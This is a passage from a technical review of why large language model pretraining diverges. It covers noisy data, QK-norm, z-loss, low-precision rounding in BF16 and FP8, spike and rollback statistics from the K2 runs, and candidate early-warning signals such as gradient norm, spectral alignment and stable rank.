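| Peak learning rate | 0.0325 to 0.0525 | 0.0185 |
| Largest logit above which some seeds diverged | about 4,000 | about 1,800 |
| Size of the parameters | grew with the learning rate | did not grow with the noise ratio |

Both thresholds also held in the three other models they tested this way.

An alarm set at 4,000 would have missed every noisy failure. Even at 70 percent noise, where all 20 runs diverged, the logits at step 1,000 never reached that level. Lowering the alarm to 1,800 would catch both kinds of failure, but it would also go off at a logit of 3,000, which is safe for a run on clean data. To choose the right threshold, an engineer would have to know in advance whether the data is noisy.

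The thresholds are more useful for diagnosing a run that has already failed. If the run's largest logit at step 1,000 was between 1,800 and 4,000, Zhang and colleagues would suspect the data rather than the learning rate. That could keep a team from lowering the learning rate when it should be cleaning the data. However, they tested noisy data and very high learning rates separately, so the threshold for a run with both is unclear.

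A threshold of this kind can identify settings in which some seeds will diverge, but not which seeds. In the experiments with high learning rates, at least one of the 20 seeds diverged whenever a setting exceeded 4,000. Every run that diverged was above the threshold, so a low reading is reassuring, but some runs above it trained normally. If, for example, three of a setting's 20 seeds would diverge and all 20 runs exceed the threshold, stopping every run above it would prevent three failures but also end 17 healthy runs.

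The threshold also depends on when the team measures the logits, which may be why it is lower than Wortsman and colleagues' 10,000. Measuring later would give the logits more time to grow, but the earliest divergence in Zhang and colleagues' experiments began at around step 1,000, so even the measurement at that step came too late to be a warning.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of divergence have distinct mechanisms, but the evidence is mixed. The noisy runs had smaller parameters and logits, but they also used a much lower learning rate. Adam takes smaller steps at a lower learning rate, so the lower rate could partly explain both differences. Testing noisy data at several learning rates would separate the effect of the noise from that of the learning rate.

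The logits grew because the queries and keys got longer, as in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, and QK-norm prevented both kinds of divergence. Noise may be another trigger for the same breakdown in attention.

### What QK-norm fixes

In the 540-million-parameter model, QK-norm prevented every divergence at noise ratios from 30 to 70 percent. At 70 percent, all 20 runs diverged without QK-norm and none did with it, a difference too large to be chance. The runs with QK-norm also had a slightly lower training loss than the runs without it that did not diverge.

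Even among runs that didn't diverge, a higher noise ratio led to a higher loss on the clean tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend cleaning the data if possible and otherwise using QK-norm.

They report this test only for a ten-layer model, so it doesn't show whether QK-norm would be enough for the 35-layer one. QK-norm also doesn't prevent every instability that depends on the data. All the models in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* used it, and some batches still triggered loss spikes. But many recent models include QK-norm, so the divergence rates Zhang and colleagues measured without it probably overstate the risk for those models.

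### A study that found no collapse

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found random noise to be nearly harmless. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on web text with 1, 5 or 20 percent noise added. None collapsed in 300,000 steps. Adding 5 percent noise raised the loss on clean text by only 0.2 percent, and adding 20 percent raised it by about 1 percent.

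Their explanation assumes that random passages never resemble real text. The model can then identify from the preceding tokens which kind of passage it is processing, and learning to predict the noise hardly interferes with what it has learned about language. This explanation applies less well when the noise is scattered through a document, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, because a noise token can follow any clean word.

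Zhang and colleagues reply that Ru and colleagues tested only noise drawn uniformly from the full vocabulary, which Zhang and colleagues found to be the kind least likely to cause divergence. The reply is only partly right, because Ru and colleagues also trained a model on data with 5 percent noise drawn from a bell curve over the token numbers. The curve had a standard deviation of 500, so about 95 percent of the noise came from roughly 2,000 tokens. This model ended with a lower loss on clean text than the one trained on uniform noise. Narrower noise may therefore harm the loss less while making divergence more likely, so a small effect on the loss doesn't show that a type of noise is safe.

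The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Ru and colleagues used a much smaller model and less noise than Zhang and colleagues did in most of their experiments. Ru and colleagues also describe training only one model on each noisy dataset, so they could have missed the instability by chance. Even if a setting failed half the time, four runs would all be smooth about 6 percent of the time.

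### From artificial noise to real text

Zhang and colleagues' harshest experiments are far from realistic, since a sensible training set would not consist mostly of five random tokens. Their learning rate was also fairly close to the limit for clean data, as clean runs of the 540-million-parameter model diverged at less than three times the learning rate used for the noisy runs. The same noise might not have caused divergence at a much lower learning rate, but they didn't test this.

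The nearest equivalent in real data is repetitive text. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two loss spikes at the very start of a language model's training. The team traced them to sequences with unusually little variety, such as a single token repeated across the whole context.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* found a similar pattern in the batches where spikes had occurred. Many contained long runs of repeated n-grams (short sequences of tokens). The same repeated sequence could trigger a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data. This fits the finding that larger models are more sensitive to noise, although the paper studied spikes rather than lasting divergence.

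The repeated text alone wasn't enough to cause a spike. A sequence that triggered one could be harmless after the team reshuffled the data, and the same sequences also appeared in batches without spikes. The team now removes documents in which an n-gram of up to 13 tokens repeats 32 or more times, and the training software ignores any remaining repetitions when it computes the loss. In a direct comparison, ignoring them eliminated many of the spikes in the gradient norm, but the norm still grew slowly.

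## Failures that appear only late in long runs

Some failures begin only after a run has looked healthy for most of its length, which is too late for Zhang and colleagues' short tests with noisy data to show them. In these cases, the scale that matters is training length, and even a very small model can fail.

### Output logits that drift

The PaLM team was the first to report output-logit divergence, in which the output logits keep growing in magnitude. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in small models, where it appeared towards the end of training, whereas attention logits grew out of control early. When they trained without weight decay, output-logit divergence occurred at every model size they tested.

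The PaLM team's remedy was z-loss, which adds a penalty to the loss:

$$10^{-4}\,\log^2 Z, \qquad Z=\sum_j e^{y_j}.$$

If every output logit $y_j$ rises by 300, so does $\log Z$. The z-loss penalty is then about 9, several times a language model's normal loss. When $\log Z$ is only 10, the penalty is 0.01, so z-loss barely affects a model whose logits stay small.

The direction of the drift varies. The logits became very negative in Wortsman and colleagues' models, but *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports growth towards positive infinity. The paper also notes that the only open models whose reports discuss the problem, such as PaLM and Gemma, are connected with Google. It points to a difference in software: PyTorch automatically protects sensitive calculations from low precision, but programmers using Google's Flax library often have to do this by hand.

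### Why Adam shifts the average logit

The last layer stores a vector $e_i$ for each vocabulary item and multiplies it by the token's final vector $h$ to get the output logit $y_i=\langle e_i,h\rangle$. Let $t_i$ be 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to $e_i$ is $(p_i-t_i)\,h$, and over the whole vocabulary these gradients add up to

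$$\sum_i (p_i-t_i)\,h = (1-1)\,h = 0,$$

because the probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one $t_i$ is 1. Plain gradient descent therefore never moves the average of the vectors $e_i$.

Adam does move the average. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first is correct, and one entry of $h$ equals 1. The gradients for that entry are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to zero. But Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so on the first step it raises the first token's entry by about $\eta$ and lowers each of the other two by about $\eta$. The average falls by about $\eta/3$. Later in training, the imbalance comes mainly from token frequency, because rare tokens have small second moments and Adam enlarges their updates. Each shift grows with the learning rate, and the shifts have more time to accumulate in a longer run.

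In exact arithmetic this drift would do no harm. If $\mu$ is the average of the vectors $e_i$, it contributes the same amount, $c=\langle\mu,h\rangle$, to every logit, and the softmax ignores a shared shift:

$$\frac{e^{y_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j+c}}=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}.$$

The gradient passed back to the rest of the model is $\sum_i(p_i-t_i)\,e_i$. Subtracting $\mu$ from every $e_i$ changes it by $-\mu\sum_i(p_i-t_i)$, which is zero. So without weight decay, the drift should affect neither the predictions nor what the model learns.

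### Rounding large logits

BF16, the usual 16-bit format, stores numbers with eight significant binary digits, so the representable values between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ are $2^{e-7}$ apart. This spacing is about 0.03 near 4 and 2 near 300.

Suppose two logits are 4 and 5. BF16 stores both exactly, and the softmax gives probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If drift raises them to 300 and 301, BF16 rounds 301 to 300 and both probabilities become 0.5. Most software subtracts the largest logit before computing the softmax, but this can't restore a difference that rounding has removed. The damage depends on how large the average logit is relative to the spread of the logits.

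Two other studies show the effect of such rounding on gradients:

- *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) reports that storing logits in BF16 changed the last layer's gradient by 3 to 4 percent in two GPT-2 models. When the researchers multiplied the logits by four, the error rose to between 12 and 16 percent.
- *FoAViS* (2026) describes a vision system that learns where to look next. BF16 produced ties for the largest logit in 10 to 25 percent of its probability maps. This greatly enlarged the gradients for choosing where to look, though it did not by itself explain the system's loss of accuracy.

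### Healthy for most of the run

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* tests whether this rounding can end a long run. The paper calls the resulting failures "time-bomb spikes", though they are divergences. The models used QK-norm, which ruled out attention-logit growth as a cause. They were trained without weight decay, and weight decay would have delayed the failures.

The researchers first trained models of 404 million parameters for about 730,000 steps on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount usually considered compute-optimal for that size. They tried the same seven learning rates as Wortsman and colleagues, from 0.0003 to 0.3. The losses followed similar paths for much of training, but at several of the higher rates the loss then rose until the end.

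Next they trained models of 28 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1 for 4, 8, 12 or 16 billion tokens. The shorter runs ended before severe trouble appeared, while the longer ones had larger logits and eventually a rising loss. A short test would have missed the failure even with the same model. The runs don't fully isolate the effect of length, because the learning rate decays during each run, so longer runs also spend more steps at high rates.

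The most informative experiment changed only the last layer's precision, in 28-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens. With "mixed" BF16, the standard choice, the computer stores the weights in 32-bit numbers (FP32) but multiplies them in BF16. With "true" BF16, it also stores the last layer's weights and Adam's averages in BF16. The table shows how many of five seeds failed, and a dash means the paper reports no runs.

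| Last layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Mixed BF16 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| True BF16 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the logits grew in FP32 too, but only the BF16 runs failed. If precision made no difference, a split of five failures to none would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that the drift becomes harmful only in combination with rounding. The comparison with true BF16 is harder to interpret because storing weights in BF16 can also erase small updates.

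FP32 may only postpone the problem. Five runs were smooth, but they stopped at 16 billion tokens, and with so few runs the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent. The logits would have to grow enormously before the problem returned, though, because the gap between neighboring FP32 values doesn't reach 2 until the values reach about 17 million.

### Two kinds of rounding error

The researchers compared several ways to prevent the failure at a learning rate of 0.1. One, μ-centering, subtracts the average vector $\mu$ from every $e_i$ after each step. Another uses stochastic gradient descent with momentum for the last layer only, which keeps the updates summing to zero. They also tested another group's corrected softmax, which avoids a rounding error. When a model is very confident, ordinary software can round the correct token's gradient to zero but not the other tokens' gradients,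 so the gradients no longer sum to zero.

| Change to the last layer | Failures in mixed BF16 | Failures in true BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| z-loss | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| μ-centering | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Corrected softmax | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

μ-centering prevented every failure, even though in exact arithmetic it would not change the model's predictions or learning. This result supports the rounding explanation especially well.

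The corrected softmax prevented all five failures in mixed BF16, the setting most teams use, even though it doesn't correct the drift and can't recover differences between logits that BF16 has already rounded away. Rounding in the gradient may therefore matter as much in mixed BF16 as rounding in the logits, although *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* emphasises the logits. But the correction may only have delayed failure past the end of the run, as it delayed failure for a while in true BF16.

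The remedies differ in how much computation and memory they need. Computing the last layer in FP32 is the most direct, but it slows one of the model's largest matrix multiplications and doubles the memory for the logits. The others add little computation, and gradient descent with momentum saves memory because it keeps one running average per parameter instead of Adam's two. In the 404-million-parameter models, it was stable at all seven learning rates, while every version with Adam in the last layer failed at the highest rate, including tuned versions with z-loss or μ-centering. But in true BF16 it learned more slowly and ended with a noticeably higher loss than the other remedies.

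All these failures occurred at learning rates far above those of large runs. In mixed BF16, the 28-million-parameter models failed only at learning rates of 0.03 and above, over 200 times the peak rate of the K2-Horizon flagship. Large models with weight decay and ordinary learning rates may drift too slowly for rounding to matter. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not transfer to failures that arise naturally in larger models. The experiments also can't rule out the software explanation for why Google's models seem prone to the problem, because the team also used Flax.

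### Does the rounding error give a warning?

At each logging step, the team measured the error directly by recomputing the output logits in FP32 from the same final vectors $h$ and taking their root-mean-square difference from the BF16 logits. In the unprotected runs, this difference grew by orders of magnitude before the loss diverged.

This makes it a plausible warning signal, but the paper does not report how many steps of warning it gave or how often it would have raised a false alarm. The runs with the corrected softmax suggest that false alarms would be a problem. In mixed BF16, their error kept growing well above that of the runs with z-loss, so an alarm based on error growth could have stopped all five, yet none had failed by the end.

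A fairer test would use the mixed-BF16 runs at a learning rate of 0.03, where two seeds failed and three didn't. If the error rose much earlier in the two that failed, it could predict which runs will fail. Without that comparison, the error is better evidence of the cause than of when a run will fail. An alarm for this failure may not be worth developing, because z-loss adds so little computation that it can be used from the start.

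### Eight-bit training after 200 billion tokens

An earlier case involved the even less precise FP8 formats, which use eight bits per number. They make training faster but cover only a narrow range of values. In the version normally used for weights and activations, representable values near 4 are 0.5 apart, compared with 0.03 in BF16. Published tests of FP8 training for language models had covered at most 100 billion tokens. *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2024) extended them to 2 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter model trained normally in FP8 at first but diverged after a little over 200 billion tokens, while the same model in BF16 did not diverge.

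Fishman and colleagues traced the failure to SwiGLU, a common function inside the feedforward layers. For an input $x$ and two weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, it computes

$$\langle x,w_1\rangle\,\langle x,w_2\rangle\,\sigma(\langle x,w_2\rangle),$$

where $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 as its input increases. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ point in the same direction, the output grows with the square of the input. When both products are 10, the output is about 100, and doubling the input makes it about 400. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, training with weight decay eventually makes the two vectors identical or opposite.

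In the failed run, the two vectors were nearly uncorrelated at first and became strongly correlated between 125 and 210 billion tokens. Their outputs then occasionally jumped. The software scaled numbers to fit the FP8 range based on the largest values in recent steps, so its scaling did not account for these sudden outliers. Keeping only the SwiGLU output in BF16 prevented the divergence, which is good evidence that the problem was there. A modified function that scales each channel separately also prevented it, while keeping everything in FP8.

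The correlation might have given tens of billions of tokens of warning. But the researchers measured it in a channel they knew had produced outliers, and a team monitoring a live run would not know which of many thousands of channels to watch.

Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, question whether SwiGLU is the whole explanation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 420 billion tokens in FP8, using a different activation function whose output also grows quadratically, and the model stayed stable. Their design suppressed outliers in other ways, so quadratic growth may be dangerous only when the rest of the model lets outliers build up. Their function has no second weight vector to align with the first, so the result doesn't rule out Fishman and colleagues' mechanism.

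In one failed run, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values changed well before the loss diverged. Kurtosis is high when a few entries of a vector are much larger than the rest. It departed from its usual slow growth after 3 billion tokens, the gradient norm began to spike consistently at 12 billion, and the loss had clearly diverged by 15 billion. That 12-billion-token lead would be ample time to react, but the evidence is one failed run compared with one successful run, with no count of false alarms.

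Hernández-Cano and colleagues also report that larger models diverged later when attention used FP8 too. This is hard to interpret because the larger models also had bigger batches and lower learning rates. The step counts below are calculated from the batch sizes.

| Design | Parameters | Peak learning rate | Tokens before divergence | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 390 million | 0.001 | 0.7 billion | 1,300 |
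| Llama 3 | 1.5 billion | 0.00025 | 1.1 billion | 1,000 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.00015 | 6.6 billion | 3,100 |
| OLMo 2 | 390 million | 0.001 | 3.3 billion | 6,300 |
| OLMo 2 | 1.5 billion | 0.00025 | 15.9 billion | 15,200 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter Llama model failed after fewer steps than the smaller one. The lower learning rates could explain much of the remaining delay. Even so, an engineer who tested every size on the same number of tokens could wrongly conclude that the largest model was safe.

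FP8 training has also failed in larger models and late in a production run. *μnit Scaling* (2025) trained standard models in FP8 at sizes from 1 to 13 billion parameters, and only the largest failed to converge properly. In the open language model project *Apertus* (2025), the team switched the 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Training became 26 percent faster and stayed stable for 300 billion tokens. The loss then rose substantially, which a trial of 200 billion tokens would have missed, and the team went back to the earlier format.

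Lower precision can also harm training gradually, without any breakdown. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained with 8-bit integers whose loss slowly became higher than that of a BF16 version, with a gap of about 0.2 after 400 billion tokens. The two runs used different software, so precision may not explain the whole gap.

One theoretical result suggests why longer runs may need more precision. *A Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Optimizers under Floating-point Quantization* (2025) proves that Adam can keep its full-precision rate of convergence if rounding errors shrink as the number of steps $T$ grows. It is enough for the errors in the gradients to fall like $1/T$ and those in the weights and second moment like $1/T^2$. Meeting these conditions in a run twice as long would take about one more bit for the gradients and two more for the weights. The conditions are sufficient but may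 not be necessary, so real runs may need less precision. Tests below FP8 are still short. In *FP4 All the Way*, Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues trained models mostly in 4-bit numbers on up to 200 billion tokens, about the point at which the 7-billion-parameter FP8 model had begun to fail.

### More data compared with a larger model

Training length can also change a model's internal state more than size does. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* found that embeddings, attention logits and output logits in mixture-of-experts models moved much further from their starting values as the amount of data increased than as the models grew. The difference was clearest in the attention logits. All three eventually settled down.

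This comparison is less surprising than it sounds because the measure is defined to be zero before training. It therefore has to rise at first as the model sees more data, but it need not rise with model size. The result also depends on the ranges tested.

The paper's formula for the best learning rate is more useful in practice:

$$\eta^* = 38.5\,N^{-0.22}\,D^{-0.35},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Ten times as many parameters lower the best rate by 40 percent, but ten times as much data lowers it by 55 percent. A learning rate chosen in a short test could therefore be too high for a long run of the same model. The formula comes from models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on about 120 billion tokens, with losses extrapolated to 500 billion. It also describes the rate that gives the lowest loss, which need not be close to the rate at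 which training fails.

Wortsman and colleagues found that training length hardly affects learning-rate sensitivity, but their longest run was less than a third as long as the 404-million-parameter runs that failed late.

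## Which signals gave warning in recent training runs

Several late failures showed signs inside the model long before the loss rose, but researchers mostly found those signs afterwards. A team training a large model has to decide in advance what to measure and how to respond.

### Clipping the attention logits of Kimi K2

*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. The team chose the Muon optimiser because, in earlier experiments, models trained with it learned more from the same amount of text than models trained with AdamW. Muon averages a weight matrix's recent gradients, then adjusts the average so that the update changes the matrix by about the same amount in every direction. But attention logits exploded more often with Muon than with AdamW.

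The team saw this in a trial model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, whose largest attention logit quickly passed 1,000. They report that such values usually bring large loss spikes and occasionally divergence, but don't say whether this trial had either. Their forecast was rougher than Wortsman and colleagues' because it relied on a single trial and no fitted trend, but it came before the expensive run.

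In response, the team developed QK-Clip, which shrinks the query and key weights of any head whose logits get too large. Let $S^h_{\max}$ be the largest logit that head $h$ produced in the current batch, and $\tau$ the chosen limit. After each optimiser step, the rule computes

$$\gamma_h = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{S^h_{\max}}\right)$$

and multiplies both the query weights and the key weights of that head by $\sqrt{\gamma_h}$. If the limit is 100 and a head reaches 400, then $\gamma_h$ is 0.25 and both sets of weights halve. Their product, and with it the logit, falls to a quarter. The rule acts on each head separately because only a few heads had exploding logits. In Kimi K2's multi-head latent attention, all heads share some of the key weights, so the rule leaves those alone and multiplies the matching query weights by the full $\gamma_h$.

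The full run used a limit of 100. The largest logit climbed rapidly to the limit, then settled below it after about 30 percent of the steps. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

This is an impressive result for a run of that size, but nobody trained the same model without clipping, so it isn't clear that it would have failed. The limit of 100 was also far below the levels at which others saw divergence, which were above 10,000 for Wortsman and colleagues and above about 4,000 for Zhang and colleagues. But a logit 20 higher than the others already puts nearly all of a token's attention on one token, so the limit doesn't rule out entropy collapse. If clipping did prevent a failure, it probably did so by keeping the logits from becoming too sensitive to small weight changes.

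A limit of 100 on attention logits would be far too low for a general alarm. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* reports that 26 to 28 attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a healthy model, exceed it before fine-tuning starts. The researchers therefore gave each head its own limit, 10 percent above its largest logit in the first ten steps. The rule still clipped eight times in one run, although they concluded that the model needed no clipping. These false alarms disturbed training. One tracked quantity had stayed within 2 percent of its level in an unclipped run, but after the first clip it rose to 12 percent above that level.

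### Counting spikes in K2-V2 and K2-Horizon

Despite their names, K2-V2 and K2-Horizon have no connection with Kimi K2. *K2-V2* describes a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, and the six K2-Horizon models are its successors. For both, the K2 Team measured how unusual each step's loss was:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, and $m_t$ is its median over a trailing window that covers 1 percent of the run. $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of the losses in that window from the rolling median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Medians work well here because a brief spike hardly changes them. The team counts a spike when $z_t$ exceeds 5. In one spike from the K2-Horizon flagship, the loss reached 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89, for a score of about 15. At that point in the run, any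 loss above about 0.95 would have counted.

The K2-Horizon team grouped neighbouring steps into episodes, each ending once the score had stayed below 2 for three steps. The table below, from *K2-Horizon*, separates the episodes that remain in the final model's history from those on branches the team later abandoned. A rollback is a return to a checkpoint more than 250 steps back. The rates in the last column are the number of rollbacks divided by the planned length of the run.

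| Model | Episodes kept | Episodes abandoned | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 |

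The flagship model needed the most rollbacks relative to the length of its training run, but instability did not rise steadily with size. The 7-billion-parameter model was much less stable than the 32-billion-parameter model. Both processed the same batches in the same order, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

Size alone may not explain the flagship's trouble either. It used larger batches and different data, and it lacked a protection that the four mid-sized models had. Those models normalise each token's vector in groups of 1,024 to 1,280 entries, which limits each entry to about 36. The flagship normalises all 6,144 entries together, which allows values up to 78. The team says the grouped version made training substantially more stable.

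A spike score above 5 is a poor reason to interrupt a run. The 3.7-billion-parameter model had 226 spike episodes and only one rollback, so rolling back after every spike would almost always have been a mistake. Half of the flagship's episodes in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer. A spike's width seems more informative than its height. The K2-V2 team rolled back only after wide spikes, which had sometimes hurt the model's performance on other tasks.

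The number of abandoned episodes also overstates the number of separate failures, because each replay of the same steps counts again. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of it. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past this point. New spikes then appeared a few hundred steps later, and the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 worked.

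This resembles PaLM's training, in which a batch caused a spike only when the model was in a particular state. It also suggests that if a run keeps spiking at the same step after restarts, the checkpoint is probably already in a bad state, and the team should restart from an earlier one. The K2 Team let its monitor keep retrying so that repeated failures would alert an engineer.

The learning-rate schedule may indicate when to expect spikes. In K2-V2, whose learning rate decayed throughout training, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of the run. The smallest K2-Horizon model also had a decaying rate, and 91 percent of its spike episodes came in that period. The other K2-Horizon models kept their peak rate, and only 43 to 67 percent of their episodes came that early, compared with the 40 percent expected from an even spread. The team suspects that the constant rate let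 spikes continue, though it didn't train the same model under both schedules.

K2-V2's training also stalled when the learning rate fell below about $1.5\times10^{-6}$, or 1 percent of its peak. The loss stopped improving and the overall size of the parameters stopped changing. The team suspected that the updates had become too small for the number format, and held the rate at that level instead of letting it fall to zero.

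### How little the gradient norm predicted

The gradient norm takes little compute to record and spiked shortly before GLM-130B's collapses, so it is an obvious candidate for a warning signal. However, a fixed threshold would be hard to choose because the norm can also drift over a run. In K2-V2, even ignoring spikes, it drifted upwards for half the run and then declined.

For the K2-Horizon flagship, the team used a regression to estimate the probability of a spike starting at each step from the gradient norm in the steps before it. The regression controlled for how recently the run had spiked or restarted and for the number of recent spikes. Without these controls, it could overstate how well the gradient norm predicts spikes, because a spike can leave the norm high and another spike often follows soon. Restarts cause a similar problem, since a resumed run may spike at the same place again.

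The norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. For each standard deviation that the logarithm of the norm was elevated in those steps, the odds of a spike were higher by a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. Including the norm from 11 to 100 steps before a spike did not measurably improve prediction in either phase.

Even the signal in the last ten steps is weak because spikes are rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 starts a spike. A gradient norm three standard deviations above normal would multiply the odds by about 7, so the probability of a spike at the next step would still be below 1 percent. The team adds that the rise in gradient norm may be part of the spike itself.

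These results fit the evidence from image models, where Adam's outdated second moment gave at most eight steps of warning. But the regression used only one model and one signal, the norm of all the gradients combined. GLM-130B's abnormal gradients came mainly from its embedding layer, so measurements of individual layers might give more warning.

### Inputs that all point the same way

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, propose watching the inputs to a layer. Every weight matrix stretches inputs most along one direction, its principal singular vector $u_1$. For an input vector $h$, the spectral alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two:

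$$\mathrm{SA} = \frac{\langle h, u_1\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert u_1\rVert}.$$

In a healthy layer, some inputs in a batch should have positive values and others negative ones, so the average is near zero. For example, four inputs with values of 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.2 average to zero. If the values are −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, all four inputs have the same sign. It doesn't matter which sign they share, because the sign of $u_1$ is arbitrary.

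A one-sided batch is dangerous because the gradient of a weight matrix is built from the layer's inputs. If those inputs all point along $u_1$, the updates keep acting on the direction that the matrix already stretches most. Qiu and colleagues derive an approximate formula in which this stretching grows at every step. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, a simple network without attention or normalisation, and inputs almost parallel to $u_1$. In the experiments, the average alignment was only about −0.2, far from parallel.

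They tested the signal on two failures that they provoked:

- A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 failed at around step 11,000 because of a known problem with a fast attention program in BF16. In a key matrix in the second layer, the average alignment fell below −0.2 by step 6,671, about 4,300 steps before the explosion.
- A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters failed at around step 647 at a learning rate of 0.005. In a feedforward matrix in the tenth layer, the average reached about −0.2 by step 76, about 570 steps before the explosion.

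In each case, the average stayed near zero in a comparison run that trained normally. Other measurements were less consistent. The gradient norm of the attention matrix fell from 0.08 to 0.01 as the GPT-2 model approached failure. The largest stretching factor of the weights was 7.5 in a stable attention layer but only about 2.5 before the failure in the feedforward layer, so no single threshold would have worked for both.

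The lead times look good, but the test was easy because Qiu and colleagues already knew which runs would fail and used the growth of the weights to find the layers worth examining. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the stable run had a learning rate of 0.001, so the one-sided inputs may only reflect the failed run's higher rate. The advantage over simpler signals also seems smaller than the thousands of steps Qiu and colleagues claim. In the GPT-2 model, abnormal growth of the attention weights was visible by about step 8,000, some 1,300 steps after the alignment had shifted. Two failed runs and two healthy ones are too few to give a useful estimate of misses or false alarms, and nobody applied a preset threshold to a new run.

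### Weight matrices that lose their stable rank

Another proposed signal shows how evenly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. If its singular values are $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, its stable rank is

$$\mathrm{srank}(W) = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}.$$

*MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that stable rank fell before a training failure. Stable rank falls when one singular value grows much larger than the rest. If a matrix has 64 singular values, all equal to 1, its stable rank is 64, and if one of them grows to 10, the stable rank drops to 1.6. Stable rank is closely related to the index of Qi and colleagues, who looked at the share of the largest singular values in the attention matrices.

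Ren and colleagues explain the danger by following a small change through the layers. At a fixed total size, a matrix with a lower stable rank stretches its main direction more. The effect compounds if the output direction that one layer stretches most lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose each of $L$ layers can stretch a change by at least a factor $M$, and the alignment between neighbouring layers is at least $a$, where 1 is perfect. The whole network can then stretch it by at least

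$$\frac{(aM)^L}{a}.$$

With $M=2$ and $a=0.6$, this minimum is about 130 for 24 layers and over 10,000 for 48. Gradients passing back through the layers can grow in the same way. The argument may explain why deeper models are less stable, which Zhai and colleagues' argument about width could not. Ren and colleagues describe the mechanism as sufficient for failure in the cases they studied, but not as the cause of every failure.

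In a very narrow, 24-layer model with only 5 million parameters, the stable rank of the early layers dropped sharply around step 20,000, and the alignment between layers increased. The gradients began to explode at about the same time, and training failed at around step 30,000. These changes therefore appeared roughly 10,000 steps before the failure, but their lead over the rise in gradient norm seems to have been much shorter.

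Ren and colleagues' remedy, MSign, resets a matrix's singular values at regular intervals. It makes all the nonzero values equal, then rescales the matrix to its previous overall size. They tried it at four model sizes, in setups where ordinary training had failed.

| Parameters | Layers | Learning rate | Failure without MSign | With MSign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 24 | $6\times10^{-4}$ | around step 30,000 | stable |
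| 40 million | 28 | $3.5\times10^{-4}$ | around step 50,000 | stable |
| 1 billion | 16 | $10^{-3}$ | around step 2,000 | stable |
| 3 billion (mixture of experts) | 16 | $10^{-3}$ | around step 3,000 | stable |

The larger models failed sooner, but they also had higher learning rates. In the two smallest models, MSign prevented failure when applied every 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. An interval of 100,000 steps was too long, because both models normally failed well before then. Resetting only the attention matrices prevented failure, while resetting only the feedforward matrices did not. At the larger sizes, MSign slowed training by about 5 to 6 percent.

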